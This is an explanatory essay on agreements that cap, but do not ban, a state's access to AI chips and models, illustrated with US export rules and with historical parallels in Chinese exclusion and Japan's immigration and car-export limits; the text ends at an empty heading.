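# Bilateral agreements that limit another state's AI deployments without prohibiting them

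## What is an agreement that limits AI use without banning it?

An agreement of this kind lets one state restrict another's access to or use of artificial intelligence, but requires the restricting state to keep some access open. In a hypothetical example, state A's companies design the world's best AI chips, and state B wants them. The two governments agree that A's companies may sell B up to 100,000 chips a year. B may use them only for civilian purposes, and A's auditors may visit the data centres to count the chips and check who is using them. In return, A promises that supply will not fall below 40,000 chips a year.

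The agreement's ceiling, the most it allows, is 100,000, and its floor, the least it guarantees, is 40,000. A keeps its discretion between the two. The floor makes this arrangement unusual, because governments often restrict exports but rarely promise in advance not to stop them. Without it, A could cut sales to zero in any year and still comply with the agreement. A limit is non-prohibitive if it leaves some real access or deployment lawful. The word "real" excludes a floor of, for example, ten chips, which would be of no use to B.

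A limit on the number of chips allows more computing whenever a faster chip comes out. US export rules therefore use a measure of computing power, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, told exporters to add up the TPP of every circuit and provided for countries with their own TPP allocations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or some 16,000 TPP each. State B's ceiling, if it bought H100s, would come to 1.6 billion TPP. TPP measures a chip's arithmetic but not its memory, which matters a great deal when the chip is running a finished model.

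### Who consents to what

A is the supplier and B is the recipient. B agrees to the ceiling, the civilian-use condition and the audits, and A agrees to the floor. The United States' AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is of this type, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the Gulf partnerships still had significant gaps in governance and oversight.

Not every supplier wants such a bargain. A December 2024 Carnegie Endowment article divided American opinion into three camps. Advocates of control would keep the best chips and models within a small group of allies, while advocates of diffusion would sell widely before China does. Advocates of leverage would trade access for political and technological concessions, the only one of the three strategies that requires a bargain with the other state.

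A host state can also limit what enters its own territory. In an 1880 agreement with the United States, China accepted that Washington could limit the immigration of Chinese labourers but "may not absolutely prohibit it". A similar agreement on AI might cap the share of a country's hospitals or power stations that run on foreign systems. There is demand for such limits. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) observes that regulators may find a Chinese controller inside a critical process unacceptable at any price. A host can keep foreign products out without anyone's permission, but the sending state's consent spares it protest and retaliation. In return, the host promises not to shut out the sending state's products entirely.

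Finally, two rivals can accept the same limit on themselves. Suppose A and a third state, C, both build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and each agrees to devote no more than a fixed amount of computing power to military uses. Each accepts this reciprocal limit because the other does. Neither supplies the other, so neither can cut the other off, and everything under the ceiling stays lawful without a separate promise. The drawback is that a side that suspects cheating has no deliveries to stop. It can complain or exceed the ceiling too. An equal ceiling may also constrain the two sides unequally, because the side with more computing power would reach it first.

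### What the parties can limit

Chips are the easiest thing to count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, licenses physical goods by number and by dollar value. Its rules ordinarily let an exporter exceed the licensed value by up to 10 per cent, but never the licensed number. Chips are also hard to take back, because once they are in B's territory, A can do little except stop the next shipment. The control camp in the Carnegie article fears that a host government with physical access could steal the models on the machines, or seize the data centre as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

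B's companies need not own chips, because they can rent time on machines in someone else's data centre, which export lawyers call remote access. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026 BIS changed its position with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has heard public comments. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop restricted customers from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides on these licences case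 by case, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters can therefore go above 12 million with permission, which makes the limit softer than the ceiling in the invented agreement, and the rule sets no floor.

Model weights are the numbers that encode what a model learned in training, and they can be stored in a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware and make more copies, so a yearly quota on weights would restrict very little, and BIS's licensing rules set quantity limits only for goods, not for software or technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing, introduced BIS controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the weights controls along with most of the rule's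 other provisions.

The supplier has the most control when it offers a model as an online service. The weights and chips stay in the supplier's country, and B's users send requests over the internet. The supplier can meter those requests, refuse some kinds, or end the service the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the American AI company received an order on 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not verify nationality in real time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

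A restriction on some users became a ban on all of them because there was no way to tell them apart. Separating users is difficult. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that people also reach such models indirectly, through office software and automated agents that pass requests along.

### Training and deployment

Training uses a great many chips on one job for weeks or months, while deployment, the use of the finished model, continues for as long as people use it. The Carnegie article notes that in some scenarios running a model takes fewer cutting-edge chips than training a frontier model does. A ceiling low enough to keep B from training its own frontier model may therefore hardly affect B's use of models that others have trained. The effect depends on the volume of use, since answering a whole population's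 daily requests can also take an enormous amount of computing.

Limits on AI use are hard to draft because the same chips can train AI models and run them. A cluster that one state sold to another for reading hospital scans can be switched to training, or to military planning, without any chips crossing a border. An agreement can limit training by capping the size of the cluster, but to limit deployment it has to name users, purposes or places, and someone has to look inside the data centre to apply those terms.

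The November 2026 rule has provisions of the second sort. A data centre that begins to serve restricted customers above the threshold needs new authorisation even if its chips arrived lawfully for another purpose, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also waives the licence requirement if the computing serves only commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for shoppers and social media users, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

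The two kinds of limit also have different effects when they tighten. Losing access for training sets a state back by some months, while losing access for deployment may stop its tax office from working. A state will therefore care more about the floor in a deployment limit.

### Treaty, executive agreement, memorandum, licence

A treaty binds the state under international law, so it still applies after the government that signed it leaves office. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to ratify one. Most treaties specify how a party may withdraw. If a treaty doesn't, the presumption under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is that a party may not withdraw. If the parties did intend to allow withdrawal, the convention requires twelve months' notice. But if Congress later passes a statute that conflicts with a treaty, American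 courts will follow the statute, even though the country is in breach of the treaty under international law.

An executive agreement has the same force in international law as a treaty, but the president concludes it without the Senate's two-thirds vote, sometimes under an existing statute. It is therefore quicker to reach, but also easier to end, since the next president can usually do so alone.

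A memorandum of understanding normally records what two governments intend and creates no legal duty, so either can withdraw, though this causes some ill feeling. A document's title does not determine whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice treated the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia as a binding agreement. Governments can also attach demanding expectations to an informal document. Pax Silica is an American-led declaration on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, stating that signing the declaration was a commitment and ruled out membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

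The exporting company normally holds the export licence and passes its conditions on to the buyer. The buyer's government is not a party, so the licence is not an agreement between states. BIS licences usually run for four years, but BIS can revise, suspend or revoke them "without notice", and it can order a shipment already at sea to turn round. A rule change by BIS (2011) made it explicit that BIS can revoke a licence even when no one has broken the rules, if a foreign policy interest arises after the licence was issued.

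Licences matter even when governments have signed a higher-level agreement, because the chips may still need them. If A promises B 40,000 chips in a memorandum but supplies them under licences it can revoke overnight, B's guaranteed minimum is only as secure as those licences. The UAE is in a similar position. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists it among the destinations for which the November 2026 rule requires a licence, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

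### Consent and unilateral control

A consent-based limit is one that the restricted state has accepted, in a treaty or in something less formal. A unilateral export control is the supplier's own law and does not legally require the other state's consent. Whether a limit is consent-based does not depend on how strict it is. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This made lawful access possible, so the limit was no longer close to a ban, but China had not agreed to it. China owed the United States no audits under the rule and had no guaranteed minimum access to invoke if the policy changed again.

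A supplier may reasonably prefer to act alone, because without commitments it can respond to a new danger within hours and reverse itself if the danger turns out to be small. Agreeing to a floor gives up some of that freedom, but in return the supplier can get help that it cannot easily command, such as access for its auditors and searches for smuggled chips by B's customs officers. Recipients, whether friends or rivals, also have reason to make concessions in exchange for certainty. For example, Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, all of which Brookings counts as exposed to US jurisdiction.

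In practice the two kinds of limit overlap. A draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 would have made chip approvals depend partly on agreements between governments, according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. The November rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS will consider in each case how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. A government that tightens its inspections to get licences more easily has made a concession, but it has not consented in the sense used here, because there is no agreement and it has been promised nothing in return. Pressure alone does not rule out consent; if it did, few treaties between a strong state and a weak one would count. But pressure does give the weaker state a reason to leave an agreement as soon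 as it can.

### Four tests

Four questions can be put to any agreement of this type, whether it concerns chips, warships or migrants:

1. Did the restricted state have a reason to agree?
2. Was the limit measurable?
3. Could the parties see a breach?
4. Did the promise not to prohibit survive?

State B has a reason to agree as long as a guaranteed 40,000 chips a year are worth more to it than what it could get elsewhere. That reason weakens if C starts to offer comparable chips without conditions. The yearly number of chips is measurable, but "civilian use" is much harder to measure, since a translation model in the interior ministry could count as civilian or not. Auditors can count machines in a building they are allowed to enter, but they will not see a cluster that B's army rents in another country. B can check A's compliance more easily, because it notices at once when deliveries stop.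 Even so, A may be able to make a breach harder to identify by leaving licence applications undecided, which delays the chips without a formal refusal.

The fourth test can be applied only when the supplier has wanted to stop. Nobody learns much about the promise if A delivers its 40,000 chips through ten uneventful years. But suppose A's newspapers report that some of the chips have turned up in C's weapons laboratories, and its legislature demands an embargo. If A still delivers the chips the following year, it has kept its promise under pressure.

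## What became of the 1880 treaty that let the United States limit but not ban Chinese immigration?

In November 1880 China agreed that the United States could limit but not ban the immigration of Chinese labourers. Eighteen months later Congress stopped that immigration for ten years. In 1888 it also shut out labourers who lived in the United States and had gone abroad on a visit, although the treaty protected their right to return. China accepted an outright prohibition in an 1894 treaty. It declined to renew that treaty in 1904, but American law kept Chinese labourers out until 1943.

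### Free migration and the first bill against it

In the Burlingame Treaty of 1868, the United States and China had agreed to free migration. Article V recognised a person's right to change home and allegiance, and welcomed migration for curiosity, trade or permanent residence. Under Article VI, each country gave the other's citizens the same rights of travel and residence as it gave citizens of the most favoured nation, the foreign state whose citizens it treated best. The treaty did not grant a right to naturalisation.

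In 1879 Congress passed a bill that barred ships from bringing more than fifteen Chinese passengers to the United States on one voyage, according to the text reproduced in Readex's *Chinese Exclusion Acts*. The bill was formally a limit rather than a ban, but President Rutherford Hayes, who vetoed it, pointed out that the number did not depend on the size of the ship and that the effect would be close to exclusion.

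The bill also ordered Hayes to cancel Articles V and VI. He accepted that Congress could end a whole treaty but argued that it could not rewrite one, because the Constitution gives the power to make treaties to the president and the Senate. He also argued that cancelling part of the treaty would release China from all of it, and American merchants and missionaries there would lose their protection. He added that arrivals were already falling, so there was time to negotiate. According to the U.S. Senate's list of vetoes, the House voted 110 to 96 to override him, well short of the required two thirds.

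### What the negotiators agreed in Peking

Hayes did not object to the goal of limiting Chinese immigration, according to HarpWeek, an archive of nineteenth-century journalism. In 1880 he sent three commissioners to Peking to get China's consent: James Angell, the president of the University of Michigan; John Swift of California; and William Trescot of South Carolina. Much of what they discussed is on record because President Chester Arthur quoted the minutes to Congress in his 1882 *Veto of the Chinese Exclusion Act*.

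The Chinese commissioners said at the outset that they would never agree to prohibit voluntary emigration. The Americans still submitted a draft that let the United States "regulate, limit, suspend, or prohibit" it. When the Chinese refused, the Americans offered to delete "prohibit" if that would resolve every difficulty. The final text went further and expressly forbade prohibition.

China also suggested specific limits. The United States could admit no more labourers in any year than had come in the busiest year so far, or keep the total in the country from rising above its present level. It could also admit labourers only every second or third year, or not at all for two, three or five years. The annual cap would have stopped nobody at first, since American immigration statistics show about 22,800 arrivals in the busiest year, 1876, and only about 5,800 in 1880. The cap on the total was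 much stricter, because the 1880 census counted about 105,000 Chinese residents, and at that level newcomers could only have replaced people who left or died.

The Americans adopted none of these figures. They said that by the right to "regulate, limit, or suspend" they meant a limit by time or number, and they kept the general wording. When the Chinese asked what laws Congress would pass, the Americans said that it might never need to pass any, and that a law could treat regions differently if, for example, the South wanted Chinese workers while California had too many. The Chinese commissioners said they were satisfied, but the treaty did not require Congress to use the power as moderately as the Americans had described.

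### Article I, phrase by phrase

govinfo's *Treaty between the United States and China, concerning immigration* gives the English text that the five commissioners signed on 17 November 1880. The power in Article I arises whenever "in the opinion of the Government of the United States" Chinese labour affects or threatens the country's interests, or endangers good order in any part of it. This is a self-judging clause, one that lets a party decide alone whether the condition for acting has been met. The condition was also very easy to meet, since trouble in a single town would do.

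Once it had formed that opinion, the United States could "regulate, limit, or suspend" the labourers' coming or residence. The Chinese commissioners took "regulate" to be a general word for the other two. Suspension let the United States stop arrivals for a time rather than only reduce them, so the treaty did not guarantee that any labourers could enter in a particular year. It also set no maximum length for a suspension and no minimum interval before the next one.

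The treaty protected Chinese immigration by providing that the United States "may not absolutely prohibit it". The word "absolutely" left a possible loophole, because a ban with a few exceptions or an end date is arguably not absolute. The next sentence of the article partly closed it by requiring any limitation or suspension to be "reasonable". Washington could therefore decide for itself whether there was a problem, but its response had to meet a standard that did not depend on its opinion, although the treaty appointed nobody to apply that standard.

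Finally, the limits could apply only to labourers. The Americans had proposed defining labourers as everyone except teachers, traders, travellers, students and the curious. The Chinese objected that this would include skilled artisans, and the Americans answered that competition from skilled workers was what Californians complained about. The treaty left out the definition without settling the disagreement. Arthur later took the American side, reasoning that Article II listed the people who kept their old freedom and that everyone else was a labourer.

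### Residents and the right to complain

Article II allowed those listed classes, and every Chinese labourer "now in the United States", to leave and return "of their own free will and accord", with the rights given to citizens of the most favoured nation. The promise to the labourers was the most exact in the treaty, because it identified them by where they were on a known date.

Under Article III, if other people ill-treated Chinese residents, the federal government would "exert all its power to devise measures for their protection". The limits of this promise of effort became clear in September 1885, when white miners at Rock Springs, in Wyoming Territory, killed at least 28 Chinese workers and drove out the rest. The Chinese legation asked for compensation. Its letter, published by the Office of the Historian, acknowledged that two earlier secretaries of state had doubted whether the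 United States was legally liable after a similar riot in Denver in 1880. In 1887 Congress paid about $147,000 for the losses at Rock Springs, without admitting that it owed anything.

Under Article IV, the United States would send China the text of any law it passed. If the law caused hardship, the Chinese minister in Washington could raise the matter with the secretary of state, who would "consider the subject with him". The secretary did not have to reply by any date or change anything, and he could not amend an act of Congress. In *Special Message*, President Grover Cleveland told Congress in April 1886 that the immigration acts had produced cases of hardship "beyond the power of the Executive to remedy".

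The 1880 treaty with China did not provide for arbitration, though governments of the time knew of this stronger way to settle disputes. In 1871 the United States and Britain had agreed to submit their dispute over Confederate warships built in British yards to five arbitrators, who ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million.

### What China wanted, and what it received

China wanted to preserve the principle of free movement, protect its people already in America and keep its merchants free to come and go. It also had reason to prefer a negotiated limit to whatever Congress might pass next, since only a veto had stopped the 1879 bill to restrict Chinese immigration.

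On the same day the commissioners signed a second treaty, on commerce and legal procedure. It barred American citizens from importing opium into China's open ports or trading in it there, and barred Chinese subjects from bringing it into American ports. China had long wanted this clause, and the United States gave up little by agreeing to it, because British merchants dominated the trade. Each country also agreed not to charge the other's ships higher duties than its own ships. In lawsuits in China between an American and a Chinese subject, an official of the defendant's nationality would try the case, and an official of the plaintiff's nationality could attend. Neither treaty let China withdraw a commercial benefit if Congress restricted immigration too far.

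The wider relationship was unequal. China signed its 1858 treaty with the United States while Britain and France were at war with China. The treaty's final article gave Americans any privilege that China later granted to another nation. Hayes observed that a general American promise of peace and good offices seemed to be "the only equivalent" for these concessions. In 1880 China was also close to war with Russia over the Ili valley in Central Asia and in dispute with Japan over the Ryukyu Islands, so it had strong reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States as well.

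Still, the Chinese commissioners refused part of what the Americans wanted, and the Americans gave way. By the first of the four tests, China had a reason to agree, and its consent was more than a formality. China's gain was in the treaty's wording. President Arthur called the treaty "unilateral, not reciprocal", a concession by China that let the United States choose when and how to use it. He concluded that the United States should be careful not to take more than China had given.

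### From suspension to exclusion

The first law that Congress sent Arthur under the treaty suspended the coming of labourers for twenty years. He accepted that Congress was entitled to its opinion about the danger, but he objected to the length. He said that twenty years was "nearly a generation" and that nothing in the minutes suggested either side had imagined such a suspension. *Harper's Weekly*, in an editorial reproduced in Thomas Nast Cartoons' *The Veto* (2014), agreed that so long an exclusion was "a practical prohibition, and therefore unreasonable". Arthur also disliked the bill's system of registration and passports, and feared that the bill would drive Asian trade away from San Francisco. He recommended a shorter experiment.

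Congress could not override the veto, so the bill's supporters cut the suspension to ten years and dropped the internal passport, according to HarpWeek. Arthur signed this version, the Chinese Exclusion Act, on 6 May 1882. It also barred Chinese residents from becoming citizens. Ten years was still twice the longest suspension that China's commissioners had mentioned, and no one outside the American government got to rule on whether it was reasonable. The official count of Chinese immigrants fell from 39,579 in the year to June 1882, when many people hurried to arrive before the suspension began, to 10 in 1887. Those figures exclude returning residents, who could still enter with a certificate from the customs service.

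The Supreme Court at first protected returning residents. Chew Heong, a labourer who had left for Hawaii before any certificates existed, came back in 1884, and officials refused to let him land. The Court ruled for him that year, reading the Act in light of the treaty and declining to assume that Congress had meant to violate it.

By 1888 American politicians wanted to change the treaty itself. On 1 March the Senate asked for a new one under which "no Chinese laborer shall enter the United States", according to Cleveland's reply a week later. Secretary of State Thomas Bayard and the Chinese minister signed such a treaty on 12 March. Under the text in the Office of the Historian's *Draught of Chinese treaty*, labourers would have been "absolutely prohibited" from coming for twenty years, the period that Arthur had refused to impose without China's consent. Residents who left could return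 if they had a wife, child or parent in the United States, or property or debts there worth $1,000. The United States would pay $276,619.75 for injuries to Chinese residents while denying liability.

In the preamble, the Chinese government stated that it "desires to prohibit" the emigration of labourers, although it had refused to consider prohibition eight years earlier. It cited the antagonism and "serious disorders" that Chinese labourers had met with in America. American violence thus became a reason for China to give up the promise in the 1880 treaty.

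The Senate amended the new treaty, and while China was considering the amendments, Congress passed a bill for total exclusion. Bayard cabled the American minister in Peking to impress on China the "necessity for instant decision", and Cleveland later sent the telegram to the Senate. Cleveland signed the bill, the Scott Act, on 1 October 1888, five weeks before a presidential election. Harper's Weekly, which supported keeping Chinese labourers out, called the law unworthy of the United States and thought that self-respect had required China to reject the treaty.

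The Scott Act cancelled every return certificate, including those of people already at sea. Immigration History's *Scott Act of 1888* puts the number stranded at about 20,000. Synapse Social's summary of Heather Lee's research describes about 176 passengers who reached San Francisco on the steamship Belgic on 7 October with certificates that were valid when they sailed. Merchants and American-born children who had travelled on labourers' papers also lost their right to land.

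### Chae Chan Ping v. United States

One of the Belgic's passengers, Chae Chan Ping, had worked in San Francisco for twelve years before visiting China in 1887. He argued in court that the treaty and his certificate entitled him to land. In May 1889 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, in an opinion by Justice Stephen Field, a Californian.

Field conceded that the Scott Act contradicted the treaties of 1868 and 1880. But he reasoned that the Constitution makes both treaties and federal statutes the supreme law of the land and ranks neither above the other, so courts apply the later one, as they do when two statutes conflict. He added that every sovereign state has the power to exclude foreigners and cannot give up that power by treaty. In his view, a return certificate was only a permission that the government could revoke at any time.

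This later-statute rule did not release the United States from its promise to China. Hayes had explained in 1879 that a conflicting statute infringes a treaty, but the treaty "still subsists between the governments", and the state in breach ought to make amends. Field likewise told China to take any complaint to the political branches. China's ministers had already protested, and they had no court or arbitrator to turn to when Washington took no action. A later Congress could also override any minimum chip supply that the United States promises in a treaty.

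Before 1888, the promise depended on a president being willing to veto bills that broke it and on more than a third of one house of Congress voting to sustain the veto. It held in 1879 and, in part, in 1882. Once a president signed such a bill, nothing else in the American system prevented the breach.

### The treaty of 1894 and its end

The Exclusion Act was due to expire in 1892, but Congress extended it for another ten years in the Geary Act. The new law also required Chinese labourers to carry certificates of residence, and those without one could be deported. The suspension, to use the treaty's term, therefore continued without a break into a second decade.

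China then accepted weaker terms than it had in 1880. The *Convention between the United States of America and the Empire of China* (govinfo), which the two governments signed in March 1894, "absolutely prohibited" Chinese labourers from entering the United States for ten years. China also agreed not to object to the registration laws. In return, registered labourers who left the United States regained the right to come back if they had close family there, or had property or debts owed to them there worth $1,000. They normally had to return within a year. Merchants, students, teachers, officials and travellers kept their right to enter.

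The convention was reciprocal in form. It let China register American labourers in its territory and required the United States to provide a yearly list of other Americans living there, including missionaries. Few American labourers worked in China, so the right to register them was of little use.

The convention would renew itself for ten more years unless either side gave notice six months before it expired. China gave notice in 1904, hoping for better terms. Congress had by then re-enacted the exclusion laws with no end date, so they continued without the convention. In 1905 merchants in Shanghai, Canton and other cities organised a boycott of American goods. President Theodore Roosevelt ordered officials to treat merchants and students more courteously, but the ban on labourers remained. In 1943, when China was a wartime ally, Congress repealed the exclusion laws and set a quota of about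 105 Chinese immigrants a year, a kind of limit that China's commissioners had proposed in 1880.

### Why the promise failed

The American negotiators accepted a limit on their own power to get China's signature, but that limit did not last. One could still argue that the treaty did not fail, because it served the exclusionists very well. It gave Congress a lawful route to a suspension of immigration, which the Burlingame Treaty had blocked. Immigration History's *Angell Treaty of 1880* treats it as the diplomatic groundwork for the 1882 Act.

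The self-judging clause explains little of what happened to the treaty. It let Congress act in 1882 without proving any danger, but the argument that year was about whether the response was reasonable, and the treaty did not leave that question to the American government's judgment. In 1888 Congress broke Article II, which had no self-judging clause.

A numerical limit would have helped more than the word "reasonable". If the treaty had capped a suspension at five years, Arthur could not easily have signed a ten-year one, and China could have pointed to the breach without debating what "reasonable" meant. An arbitrator might have had the same effect. But the events of 1888 show the limits of better drafting. Nobody doubted who had been in the United States in November 1880, and the Supreme Court acknowledged the conflict with the treaty, but China had no means of penalizing the United States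 for the breach.

Politicians from the western states kept demanding restriction and, according to HarpWeek, met no effective opposing pressure. Chinese residents could not become citizens and so could not vote. Under this domestic pressure, Congress passed exclusion laws in 1882, 1884, 1888, 1892, 1902 and 1904, all election years. A member who voted for exclusion pleased organised labour in California, while the laws harmed people who could not vote and the distant Chinese government.

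Economic competition alone doesn't explain why Congress singled out Chinese immigrants. About 789,000 immigrants entered the United States in the year to June 1882, and even in that exceptional year only one in twenty was Chinese. Congress left European labourers free to come. It also denied citizenship to Chinese people already in the country, which did nothing to reduce competition for jobs. Racial hostility explains both choices better than economic competition does, and it appeared even in the vetoes. Hayes defended the treaty in his, but he also wrote of the difficulty of assimilating "this foreign race". Because the hostility was to Chinese people as such, those who felt it were unlikely to accept even a moderate number of Chinese immigrants.

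Yet the hostility was already strong in 1879 and 1880, when the president vetoed a bill restricting Chinese immigration and his commissioners agreed that the United States would not prohibit it. Washington held back then because it feared the consequences in China. Harper's Weekly had warned in March 1879 that if Americans disregarded the parts of the treaty they disliked, China would do the same. After 1882, and again after 1888, China protested but left American merchants and missionaries alone. Retaliation would have been dangerous because other powers with warships on China's coast claimed the same privileges as the Americans. Japan, with a stronger navy and a recent victory over Russia, obtained a less humiliating arrangement in 1907.

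The treaty's vague wording best explains how a ten-year suspension could pass as lawful in 1882. The open breach of 1888 had more to do with votes and power, since exclusionists gained from it at home and China did not penalize the United States heavily for it.

### Where the comparison with AI stops

The treaty is useful evidence about promises between governments, but it restricted people rather than technology. If the United States blocks a chip shipment, the buyer's loss can usually be measured in money. The Scott Act kept people from their homes, work and families because of their nationality, and neither government had consulted them. A better treaty with a clear annual quota would still have sorted people by race. An AI limit can also hurt people, such as patients whose hospital loses a diagnostic system, but it restricts the system, which the supplier can switch back on.

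The parties to an AI agreement may also be in different positions from those to the 1880 treaty. The United States was host to Chinese labourers, not a supplier of something China needed, as a chip-exporting state would be. A state that loses its chip supply can try another seller, but China could not move its labourers' American homes and savings to another country.

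## Do limits hold better when the limited state administers them?

In the 1880 treaty, China let the United States decide how to limit the entry of Chinese labourers, and within eighteen months Congress had barred them. Japan later administered the limits itself under two understandings with Washington. It withheld passports from labourers for sixteen years from 1908, and it held down its car exports for thirteen years from 1981. But a third agreement, on semiconductors, led to American sanctions in under seven months even though Japan administered much of it, so self-administration is not enough to make a limit last.

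### Passports instead of a statute

In October 1906 San Francisco's school board ordered Japanese children into a segregated school, while Californians were demanding an exclusion law like the one against the Chinese. Immigration History's *Gentlemen's Agreement of 1907-1908* explains that President Theodore Roosevelt chose to negotiate because he did not want to offend Japan, a rising power, with a racially discriminatory law. In February 1907 he met the city's school officials and California's legislative leaders. According to Densho Encyclopedia's *Gentlemen's Agreement*, the schools readmitted Japanese pupils who were not too old for their classes. The federal government dropped its lawsuits and promised to limit the immigration of Japanese labourers.

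Japan then agreed to stop issuing passports to labourers bound for the continental United States. The two governments settled the terms in letters in late 1907 and early 1908, and Congress did not have to approve them because this was an executive agreement. The arrangement spared Japan the insult of an exclusion act while giving Roosevelt most of what such an act would have achieved.

Japan had made a similar promise in 1900, but labourers had obtained passports for Hawaii, Canada or Mexico and then travelled on to the mainland United States. In March 1907 Roosevelt ordered officials to turn back labourers who arrived on such passports. Japan therefore controlled departures, while US officials policed the onward travel that Japanese passport officers could not see.

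American statistics, which include Hawaii, show 30,226 immigrants from Japan in the year to June 1907 and 3,111 in the year to June 1909. Arrivals then rose again, passing 10,000 in 1918, because the agreement still allowed passports for returning labourers and for the "parents, wives and children" of labourers already in the country. Many men exchanged photographs with women in Japan and married them by proxy, which qualified the wives for passports. Californian exclusionists called this evasion, though the agreement plainly permitted it. Japan stopped giving passports to these "picture brides" in 1920.

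The two sides also judged the agreement by different measures. Japan's ambassador, Masanao Hanihara, calculated in 1924 that arrivals in the continental United States since 1908 had exceeded departures by only 8,681, fewer than 600 a year. By that measure the agreement had worked very well. The exclusionists were more concerned that labourers were being replaced by settled families, whose American-born children were citizens and could own land.

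Congress ended the Gentlemen's Agreement with the Immigration Act of 1924, which barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship". The Supreme Court had ruled two years earlier that this category included the Japanese. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes asked Congress to give Japan a quota like other countries', which would have admitted fewer than 250 people a year. Senators complained that they did not know the agreement's terms, so Hanihara set them out in a letter, in which he also warned of "grave consequences" if the bill passed. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge called this a "veiled threat", and senators who had been willing to recognise the agreement turned against it. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Act in May but said he would have rejected the exclusion clause if it had stood alone.

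Immigration from Japan fell from 8,801 in the year ending June 1924 to 723 the following year. A quota would have reduced it about as much, so Congress insulted Japan with little further effect on immigration. Canada made a similar agreement with Japan in 1908 and tightened it by negotiation during the 1920s. The American agreement had depended on the executive branches of both countries, and neither had given Congress a reason to keep it.

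### How Japan came to ration its cars

Under a voluntary export restraint, the exporting state limits its own sales at the importing state's request. Japan had used such restraints before 1981. In 1978 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) promised Britain it would give carmakers "strong administrative guidances", according to the trade secretary's answer in Hansard (1978). Administrative guidance was official advice that Japanese companies were expected to follow, although it did not have the force of law.

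In 1980 the three big American carmakers lost a combined $4.2 billion or so, while Japanese cars took more than a fifth of the market. Ford and the United Auto Workers union asked the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, to recommend protection. The commission refused by three votes to two because it found that the recession had hurt the industry more than imports had. The decision closed the usual legal route to a tariff or quota.

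President Ronald Reagan wanted fewer Japanese cars imported but did not want to be seen asking for a trade barrier. According to Cohen's *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, Reagan told Japan's foreign minister that he opposed quotas but that Congress might impose them, and that he could "probably" prevent this if Japan limited its exports. A Senate bill would have capped imports of Japanese cars at 1.6 million a year. Cohen doubts that the bill could have survived a veto, but Reagan never said he would veto it. American officials refused to name the figure they wanted, so the Japanese had to guess.

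Japan's carmakers opposed an export restraint at first, but MITI was more willing to accept one. Cohen writes that the ministry generally preferred limiting exports to opening Japan's own market, and that it welcomed some control over an industry with a history of ignoring its guidance. A ministry that gains power by administering a limit has a reason to maintain it.

Atsumi (2017), in *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles*, records precise terms for the restraint. The ceiling was 1.68 million cars for the year from April 1981, and in the second year Japan could raise it by 16.5 per cent of any growth in the American market. The restraint was to end by March 1984 regardless of circumstances. The table shows some of Atsumi's figures for how the outcome differed from these terms.

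| Year | Ceiling | Cars exported to the US | Cars Japanese companies built in the US |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1981 | 1,680,000 | 1,761,403 | 0 |
| 1984 | 1,850,000 | 1,851,855 | 138,572 |
| 1986 | 2,300,000 | 2,348,456 | 509,101 |
| 1990 | 2,300,000 | 1,876,055 | 1,320,031 |
| 1993 | 1,650,000 | 1,454,553 | 1,540,277 |

The ceilings cover April to March and the other figures cover January to December, so the small excesses are not breaches. In the first restraint year, the United States imported 1,833,300 Japanese vehicles against a combined limit of 1,832,500, which included separate allowances for utility vehicles and Puerto Rico.

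In March 1985 Reagan announced that he was no longer asking for a restraint. Japan raised its ceiling on car exports to 2.3 million but kept the limit because it feared new trade disputes. That December, the Los Angeles Times' *MITI Official Says Japan to End Car Export Quotas* (1985) quoted an unnamed MITI official as saying that another extension was "out of the question" without some exceptional reason. MITI extended the limit two months later. In 1992 the ministry cut the ceiling to 1.65 million, only about 5 per cent below actual exports. The Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Car Export Quota to Be Reduced* reported that it hoped to forestall protectionist legislation in Washington.

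### Why an exporter may like a limit

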